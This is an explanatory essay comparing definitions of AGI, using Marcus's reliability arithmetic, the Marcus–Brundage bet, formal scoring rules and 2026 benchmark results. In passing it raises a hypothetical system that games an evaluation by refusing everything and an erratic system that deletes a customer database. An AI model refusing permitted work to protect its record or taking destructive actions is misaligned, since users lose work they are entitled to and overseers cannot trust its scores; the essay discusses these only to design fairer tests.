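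Checking and retrying can make up the difference. Suppose the 99% system checks every step, catches nine errors in ten and retries those steps once, with the same 99% chance of success. A step then goes wrong about 0.11% of the time, mostly because the check missed an error, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to about 95%. This imperfect check helps nearly as much as cutting the system's error rate to a tenth.

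Retrying doesn't help if the system makes the same mistake every time, as it probably will if it has misunderstood a visa rule. A check that catches the mistake is still useful, because the system can then stop and ask someone. Real errors are also rarely independent. They tend to cluster in difficult jobs, and when they do, more jobs finish without any error than the formula predicts.

Human error rates also matter because Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to people's, not perfection. If travel agents got 99.5% of steps right, they would complete only about 78% of these trips without an error. The 99% system would be less reliable than that on its own, but more reliable with its check. To make this comparison for a real job, somebody has to measure how reliable people are when they have checklists and colleagues to catch their mistakes. The severity of the errors matters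 too, because a system that made half as many mistakes as a travel agent could still be worse if its mistakes left people stranded.

### The challenge to Musk and the bet with Brundage

Marcus adapted the five tests of 2022 from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They covered understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing bug-free code and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could pass at least three in 2029. Marcus clarified in 2024 that a single system had to pass all three, since three separate systems would not be general.

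Marcus first offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others offered to match it, and the stake had risen to $500,000 by the time Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk had not replied a week after the letter.

Brundage did accept a bet with Marcus, on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and sets a deadline of the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary wager, Brundage should accept these stakes only if he thought AI had a better than 91% chance of success. However, both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

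A panel of judges has broad discretion over the result. The tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost. The suggested figures are $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks so that the outcome would not depend on robotics. In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus, Marcus was the favourite, at 83%.

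Many of the ten tasks demand far more than most people can do. Marcus and Brundage describe two as expert work and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Hardly any human could do the eight needed to win. Even a system that did every ordinary and expert task would have only six successes, so it would still need two of the hardest four.

The bet is also less strict about reliability than Marcus's definition. One reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that its terms include little about repeatability, so a developer could submit the one legal brief in a hundred that happened to contain no invented cases. The judges could reject it, but the rules do not clearly require them to.

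### Which tasks AI can do in late 2026

The bet is still open. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. By the end of November, that was too pessimistic about at least the mathematics task. The table gives the most reasonable reading of the evidence and is not a ruling by the judges.

| Task | Where it appears | Standing in late 2026 |
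|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Disputed |
| Reliably answer questions about a new novel | Both | Disputed |
| Cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen | 2022 challenge | Not met |
| Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without obvious inventions | Bet | Disputed |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Bet | Disputed |
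| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Bet | Disputed |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Both | Not met as worded |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book almost unaided | Bet | Not met |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay almost unaided | Bet | Not met |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery almost unaided | Bet | Disputed |
| Convert written proofs into computer-checkable form | Both | Probably met |

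The bet requires a model to answer questions about a new film without the help of reviews, know when to laugh, and invent nothing. Google showed in February 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model could describe events in a 44-minute Buster Keaton film, but people have written about that film for a century. The task about novels is probably easier, since current models can read a whole book at once, but the answers have to be reliable and go beyond the literal text. Marcus told a reader that when a story is ambiguous, a great answer would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side.

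The obituary and legal tasks depend mostly on how often a system makes things up. It should help a lot if the system looks up every date and case before writing. Still, courts were finding invented cases in AI-assisted filings in 2025, and by then the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred such incidents worldwide. Those incidents show that lawyers used the tools carelessly, often without checking the output, so they don't rule out better results from the best systems of 2026.

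For video games, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its makers, in posts that Marcus reproduced, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a new test setup, and beat human performance on 96% of the levels. The test is close to the task, but "almost any new video game" also includes fast action games and long strategy games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game. That result predates Astra's release, so it may be out of date.

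Program length is no longer the obstacle to the coding task. In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini reported that a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. The compiler still had bugs, though, and the task requires bug-free code. Few professional programmers could reliably meet that standard either, so a better test would compare the number and seriousness of the bugs with those in human code.

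The case for AI is much weaker on the creative tasks. No AI-written book or screenplay has been generally accepted as equal to a Pulitzer or Oscar winner. One reader suggested mixing AI texts with prize-winning human ones and asking judges to pick out the AI's work, but testing whether judges can tell the texts apart is not quite the same as testing their quality. AI also does not seem to have met the test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens in unfamiliar homes, but tidying a kitchen is much easier than cooking in it.

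The proof task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. In the revised version, the AI must convert all 20 papers it is given into computer-checkable form. The papers come from different areas of mathematics and rely only on results that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or nearly there. Even a system with a 95% chance of converting each paper would convert all 20 only about 36% of the time.

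Recent results suggest that AI can probably do it anyway. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof took up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut this to 76,000 lines. Formalising other people's papers is a slightly different skill, because the system has to work out what the papers leave out, but it would be surprising if models that can write and shorten a proof this long couldn't convert 20 ordinary ones.

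The same proof is a weaker candidate for the discovery task. It is important enough, but the task allows little or no human involvement, and Alpöge guided the work for months. OpenAI's internal model had less help with the hundreds of mathematical results the company released in October, most of which reportedly needed only one prompt.

It is harder to judge whether any of these results is "paradigm-shifting", as the bet requires. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. This is a reasonable argument against calling the proof paradigm-shifting, because a paradigm shift has to change how people think about a subject. It is a poor reason to deny that the theorem is proved, though, since a computer has checked every step.

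*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus as expecting that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the list by the end of 2025. By his own count, that forecast was comfortably right. Brundage still has a year left, but he would probably need all the disputed tasks to be decided in his favor.

### Marcus on claims of AGI in 2026

In February 2026, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and a third co-author responded to a *Nature* essay arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. They wrote that flexibility, generality and reliability "remain elusive", and that models still depended heavily on people to set up tasks and correct the results. They gave little weight to AI solutions of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of the problems had remained unsolved because they were obscure rather than difficult.

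OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saw things very differently. In April, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) presented Brockman's estimate alongside a talk Marcus gave in October 2025. In the talk, Marcus suggested that AGI might not be the right goal for now, and praised AlphaFold 3, a specialised system that predicts molecular structures. So although he defends a demanding definition of AGI, he isn't urging developers to hurry to meet it.

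When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler, which makes the claim hard to test. Marcus replied the same day with a much more testable challenge, the ten tasks from the bet. He thought Astra looked like a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But he thought it was unknown how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks.

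He was similarly cautious about OpenAI's October results, writing in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that they could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or merely a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had not given the failure rate. Mowshowitz later reported that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and that its model solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. That rate is excellent for open problems, because mathematicians can discard the failures, but it would be useless for work such as preparing tax returns.

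Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but denied that AGI had arrived. He argued that an AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. This argument is weak under his own definition, because nearly every human mathematician would have needed help too, and a system can have human-level resourcefulness without being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis alone.

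Marcus's argument about Lean is much better. Even if a model made only one error per million lines, a proof of 17.4 million lines would contain about 17 errors. Lean finds such errors, so the model can keep trying until every line is right. Nothing comparable can check a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so success in mathematics may be weak evidence of reliability elsewhere.

Marcus goes too far when he compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, because people also use Claude to write software, summarise documents and do many other tasks. He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Anthropic's shorter version would be about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page.

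Marcus has softened slightly on reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from November, he acknowledged "an argument that things are improving", though perhaps not fast enough to justify companies' investments. Whether those investments pay off is a separate question from whether a system meets his definition.

### What a developer would have to show before release

Any developer claiming human-level AGI would first have to choose a group of people for comparison and test them under the same conditions as the system. Under Marcus's definition, the developer would also have to repeat whole jobs many times and count serious errors separately from trivial ones.

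Showing high reliability takes a lot of trials. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a developer needs about 300 successes in a row. For 99.9%, it needs about 3,000. The tasks also have to vary, because 3,000 versions of the same easy request would provide almost no evidence of flexibility.

Marcus argues that nobody can tell how much a model understands without knowing what it was trained on, so the developer would have to disclose the training data or let outsiders write new tasks after training ends. The same system should do all the tasks. The bet's limit on tailoring is a sensible guide, because if a company spends a year preparing its model for each task, the results demonstrate the resourcefulness of its engineers rather than of the model.

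The developer would also have to test whether the system can identify questions and tasks that are beyond its abilities. One reader of the bet suggested asking about a film that does not exist, to see whether the system replies that it has no information about the film. Refusals of tasks the system could have done have to count against it, because otherwise it could get a perfect record by refusing everything.

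Finally, sceptics should be able to test the system before release. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got early access to Astra. People who want a system to fail are more likely to try strange requests that its developer never thought of, and those requests matter most for flexibility.

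## How one system can pass one definition and fail another

Small words such as "any", "most" and "generally" cause much of the difference between the definitions, and formulas make it easier to see how each word changes a definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no single sentence can define AGI. On this view, "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks, how much each one counts, how to score them and what resources the system may use. The formulas below specify the tasks, weights and scores, and assume that the system and the people work under the same resource limits.

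### Four rules

Suppose testers choose n tasks. Let sᵢ be the system's score on task i, hᵢ the reference human's score on it, and wᵢ the share of all pay that people earn by doing it.

| Rule | The system passes if | Closest wording | What the formula omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every | sᵢ ≥ hᵢ on every task | Google Cloud: "any intellectual task" | Tasks the system could learn but cannot do yet |
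| Most | sᵢ ≥ hᵢ on more than n/2 tasks | Wikipedia: "most or all cognitive tasks" | Which tasks it fails, and how badly |
| Average | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n > (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n | Altman: "generally smarter than humans" | Weaknesses that strengths make up for |
| Pay | wᵢ adds up to more than 1/2 over the tasks where sᵢ > hᵢ | OpenAI's charter: "most economically valuable work" | Whether the system works autonomously |

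A system that only matches human performance can meet the Google Cloud and Wikipedia definitions. It would fail the other two, which use the words "smarter" and "outperform" and so require the machine to do better than people.

Altman's phrase is the hardest to translate into a formula. He probably meant better than humans at nearly everything, so a formula that averages performance across tasks is a lenient reading.

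The table has no row for the Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Marcus definitions because one score per task doesn't measure what they require. AWS requires software that is human-like and teaches itself, and Marcus requires reliability.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The reference human scores 50 in each of five groups of tasks.

| Task group | Share of pay | System X | System Y |
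|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25% | 95 | 55 |
| Writing | 30% | 80 | 55 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 95 | 55 |
| Spatial puzzles | 10% | 30 | 55 |
| Learning a new job | 30% | 20 | 55 |

X does better than the human in coding, writing and mathematics, which are three of the five groups and account for 60% of pay, and its average is 64. It therefore passes "most", "average" and "pay", but it fails "every" because of spatial puzzles and learning a new job. Y passes all four rules because it is slightly better than the human in every group, though an employer who needed a programmer would still choose X.

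If the reference human instead scores 60 in each group, perhaps because the testers recruited graduates, Y fails all four rules and X's results stay the same.

| Reference human's score in each group | Rules X passes | Rules Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Most, average, pay | All four |
| 60 | Most, average, pay | None |
| 70 | Most, pay | None |
| 85 | None | None |

So which system is closer to AGI depends on the human they are compared with. Y passes more rules than X when the human scores 50, but fewer when the human scores 60.

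Results under "most" also depend on how the testers group the tasks. If they split "learning a new job" into learning a shop job, an office job and a hospital job, and X scored 20 on each, X would pass only three of the seven groups and so fail the definition. The split wouldn't change the result under the pay rule, because the three new groups would share the same 30% of pay.

The result under the pay rule depends instead on how much of all pay goes to physical work. Suppose physical work earns 45% and X can do none of it. The five groups then share the remaining 55%, and X does better than the human on 60% of that, or 33% of all pay, so it fails. X fails whenever physical work earns at least a sixth of all pay. If Y can't do physical work either, it still passes against the original human, with 55% of all pay.

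Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence about a charter from 2018, when OpenAI still had the division. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That explains why people dropped physical tasks, but a task being hard for machines is not a good reason to leave it out of a definition.

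### How much a strength can offset a weakness

"Every" lets strengths make up for nothing, while "average" lets them make up for any weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes a family of averages that covers the ground between them:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

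| Kind of average | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 64 | 55 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 53 | 55 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 43 | 55 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 55 |

Three reasonable ways to average the five numbers give different results. X is ahead of Y on the ordinary average, behind Y on the geometric mean, and below the human's 50 on the harmonic mean.

Fourati prefers the stricter averages because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable storage. This argument is good for memory but weaker for spatial puzzles, since someone who can't solve them can still draft an excellent contract. A weakness should count more when more tasks rely on the missing ability, and no single value of p can reflect that.

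The strict averages are also very sensitive to scores near zero. Fourati applied them to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which included a zero for storing long-term memories. The ordinary average was 58% and the geometric mean was 16%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati had replaced that score with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 39%.

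### Which definitions imply which

If the rules use the same list of tasks, a system that does *better* than the human on every task passes all four, whatever the pay shares. A system that only equals the human on every task passes "every" and "most" but not the other two. Otherwise, passing one rule does not guarantee passing another. The table gives a counterexample for each remaining case, using a human who scores 50 and the original pay shares.

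| A system can pass | and fail | Scores in coding, writing, mathematics, spatial puzzles, new job |
|---|---|---|
| Every | Average, pay | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Most | Every, average, pay | 60, 0, 60, 60, 0 |
| Average | Every, most, pay | 100, 40, 100, 40, 40 |
| Pay | Every, most, average | 0, 60, 0, 0, 60 |

Passing several of the weaker rules together does not add up to "every" either, as X shows.

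"Every" and "average" are more closely connected than they appear in the table. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any choice of weights is its score on its worst task. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score, and it equals that score when the worst task has all the weight. The same reasoning applies to the system's lead over the human on each task, so a system does at least as well as the human on every task exactly when its weighted average is at least as high as the human's under every weighting.

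The weights make no difference for Y. X passes when all five groups have equal weight. It fails when spatial puzzles and learning a new job equally split more than about 62% of the weight and the other three groups equally split the rest.

This is probably the best defence of a word like "any". Someone who doesn't know which tasks will matter in ten years can rely on Y but not on X. But adding a single very hard task to the list can turn a pass into a fail, which is why Majumdar rejects rules of this kind.

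The published definitions imply one another less often than the formulas do, because they contain more than a rule about scores. A system that meets Exceptional AGI on the DeepMind scale still meets Competent AGI, because comparing it with more capable humans can only make a definition harder to meet. If Google Cloud's definition covered only what a system can already do, any system that met it would also meet the "most" reading of Wikipedia's. But a system that could learn any job in a month, and had not yet learned one, would meet Google Cloud's definition and fail Wikipedia's.

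A machine could meet either of those definitions and still fail the one in OpenAI's charter, because it could match people at every intellectual task without outperforming them, or without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying. A machine that meets the charter's definition could also fail Wikipedia's, because the work that earns most of the pay may be a minority of all cognitive tasks.

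A system that was as flexible and reliable as people, but no better, would meet Marcus's definition and fail the charter's, because it would not outperform them. A system could also meet the charter's definition and fail Marcus's if it did better work than people in most jobs but occasionally made bizarre mistakes. A machine that learned like a child but never got past a child's level could meet the opening sentence of AWS's definition and fail all four of the other rules. An excellent machine that thought very differently from people could pass those four and fail AWS's.

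### What the scores miss

Two systems can have identical scores and differ in ways that some definitions treat as decisive.

Systems can differ in how they get their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and then did the same with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people in other ways. More recently, AI models still answered medical questions accurately when key information was missing, which suggests that they had not been using it. Their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

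Mitchell makes a related point about exams for people, such as the bar exam. An employer can infer a lot from a human candidate's good score, because people who pass can usually do many related things, but a machine with the same score may not be able to do them. Under a definition based on performance, the remedy is to test those things too, but that would not settle whether the machine is "human-like" in the strict sense.

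Erratic failure is easier to measure. X's 95 in coding could mean that each of its programs is 95% right, or that 19 programs in 20 are perfect and the other scores 0 because it deletes the customer database. Majumdar's framework can separate these cases by measuring the highest score that a system reaches on all but a stated fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 1%, the steady system gets 95 and the erratic one gets 0. If it is 5%, the erratic system gets 100 and the steady one still gets 95. Anyone who wants to turn Marcus's "reliability" into a formula therefore has to decide how rare a failure must be before it stops mattering. The answer depends partly on the length of the job, because errors accumulate.

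Scores also don't measure whether a system improves after release. Suppose the test of learning a new job lasts a week, and Y takes it in one long conversation. Y scores 55 and the human scores 50. After a year in the job, the human might score 80. Y loses what it has learned whenever a conversation ends, so it would have to start again and would still score 55 after a week.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues sort definitions partly by whether they describe AI that can do tasks or AI that can learn to do them. They favour learning because it has an obvious measure, which is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The measure is useful, but it still requires a list of tasks, since a system may learn programming languages in minutes and never learn to read a floor plan.

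One of Majumdar's conditions is that a system must become competent at a task after limited practice. A system could meet this condition by learning within a conversation, so the condition would not expose Y's problem.

### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Altman described the first AGI as a point on a "continuum of intelligence". Some psychologists deny that such a continuum exists. Steven Pinker, in a GPT-3-era letter for the blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, defines intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in *Scientific American* that abilities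 can also conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad compared with a good chess program, and looks good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

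Real people are probably not good at everything, but a definition that compares machines with people does not need them to be. If humans are bad at chess, then the human score for chess, hᵢ, is low and a machine can easily pass.

Whether abilities go together is partly an empirical question. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. Pinker accepts *g* as a summary and compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves.

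In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in AI models. Among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after models specialised in reasoning appeared late in 2024. The drop suggests that a single number now summarises AI performance less well, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. The high figures are also weaker evidence of a common factor than they seem, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes scores rise together whatever the cause.

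Even a perfect correlation would not make one scale sufficient. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in coding and 10, 20 and 30 in spatial puzzles. Their coding scores predict their puzzle scores exactly, but a human could score 50 in coding, below all three models, and still do far better than them at puzzles. The correlation shows that the models rank in the same order on both tests, but not that they reach human level on both.

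A definition can meet Pinker's objection without a single scale if it states a list of tasks and, where necessary, their weights. The "every", "most" and "pay" rules only compare a system with a person on the same task, so nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics are worth a point of writing. The "average" rule does need a common scale. Suppose a stricter marking scheme for coding and mathematics left the human at 50 but gave X 60 instead of 95. X's average would fall from 64 to 50 and it would fail, although it would still do better than the human in the same three groups. The objection is therefore serious for "generally smarter", at least if that means smarter on average, but much weaker for the other rules.

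Stating a list of tasks also addresses two complaints from Goldfeder and colleagues. They call OpenAI's charter definition impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing, but a dated list stays fixed. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every possible problem. Majumdar more usefully concludes from the same theorem that any claim about general learning presupposes a particular range of tasks. The theorem is no obstacle once someone has specified that range.

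A small change to the task weights can stop a system from counting as AGI only if the system was already near the limit. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes can do this, but the proof shows something weaker. If a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, moving more than 5% of the weight to a task the system fails will always disqualify it. X passes the pay rule with 60%, so for it to fail, ten percentage points of pay would have to move from the tasks it does well to the tasks it does badly.

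Deciding who should write the list is harder. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues in Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect what a culture values at the time. Teenagers now pass calculus classes, which would have been unthinkable a few centuries ago, but that doesn't necessarily make them more intelligent than their ancestors. A developer's list will reflect what the developer values or what its system is good at. If X's developer listed only coding, writing and mathematics, X would pass all four rules. The claim that X passed would be true, and anyone who read the list could see that it left out learning a new job.

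## Whether the AI models of 2026 meet the definitions

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman and OpenAI committed themselves to much less than the claim that AGI had arrived, although the remark sounds like that claim and some headlines treated it as one.

### What OpenAI did and did not declare

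Giving his personal opinion, Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there", a remark that The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays from the Washington Post. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying "it might be about this model" on whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

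When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that Siegler quotes. He also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Gizmodo. No test of Astra could confirm or refute that prediction, because it is about what other people will say.

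OpenAI's written claims were more modest. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model but does not call it AGI.

Brockman did not define AGI in any of his remarks, so reporters chose their own definitions. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans". Forlini used a version of OpenAI's charter definition in which AI does *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. The charter itself requires AI to "outperform" humans at "most" such work, so Forlini's version covers more work but sets a lower standard of performance. Readers who agreed on everything Astra can do could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI, depending on which article they read.

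### The scores in "A Definition of AGI"

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure AGI numerically. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They based their measure on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

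| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around flight times | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just heard | 2% | 4% |
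| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, searching, copying | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is one point below the figure Fourati used. Hendrycks and colleagues described kinds of task, gave examples, and let graders use the best tests available rather than a fixed exam. One example is a question about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought there. Both models got no points for avoiding made-up answers of this kind or for storing new memories.

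A score of 100% is harder to reach than the definition suggests, because it requires mastering everything on the list. A typical graduate would probably score lower, so a system could match most well-educated adults and still fall short of AGI by this measure.

The equal weights are open to criticism because speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer accurately, counts as much as general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning each counted double, but 44% if long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally.

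*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that, in AGI scores generally, equal weights also do not make abilities equally important to the result. For example, if every leading model gets 9 or 10 points for knowledge but anywhere from 0 to 10 for memory, memory largely determines which model comes first. Like Fourati, the paper objects to letting strengths make up for a critical failure. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

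The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's web page. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored about 162. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Nobody can convert these figures into an AGI score, but they make it very unlikely that the best models would still score only 57%.

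How much higher they would score depends partly on what counts as memory. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes during long jobs and search what it read earlier. With a similar system, it could presumably say what a user had discussed the day before, which is one of the paper's example tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because the system uses one strength to compensate for a weakness. They suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights could serve as long-term memory. But they score systems on completing tasks, so a grader should probably give credit for the right answer even if the system found it in its notes.

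### Paid work

OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, seems to support the view that AI has reached human level. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model equalled or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

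These percentages include ties, but a tie does not count as outperforming a person. The tasks also come with the instructions and files the worker needs, whereas in most jobs people spend much of their time finding out what a client wants and revising the work when that changes. So a model could do very well on GDPval without being "highly autonomous".

OpenAI did not include GDPval in the launch materials for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* gives this as one reason to doubt how much the launch proves about AGI. The complaint is fair because GDPval is the test closest to OpenAI's charter, but the omission is not evidence that Astra did badly. The test may have become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models.

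AI systems had a much lower success rate on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, while the best GDPval result was close to 50%.

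The 2.5% result is too old to indicate what Astra can do. The difference between the two tests is still informative because both used real professional work and were run within a few weeks of each other. The freelance projects were longer, and many required the AI to work with video, 3D models and design software. An AI can therefore match professionals on many separate assignments long before it can replace them on whole projects.

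Astra is much better than its predecessors at using software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a workplace test called AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%.

The results table has no human scores for these tests, so it cannot show whether Astra is at human level. Astra would be ahead of skilled office workers on AutomationBench if they scored 35%, but far behind if they scored 95%.

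### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, has a human comparison. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to reuse earlier work.

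The gap seems to come mainly from memory. Astra scored at least 96.7% in the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort tested, including none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. That setup is useful for comparing models, but the adapted one is arguably fairer for comparing them with people, who do not forget everything except their notes while playing. OpenAI says it did not design the changed settings specifically for this test.

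Newer models have done better in the standard setup. Mowshowitz reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached 100% in the adapted setup.

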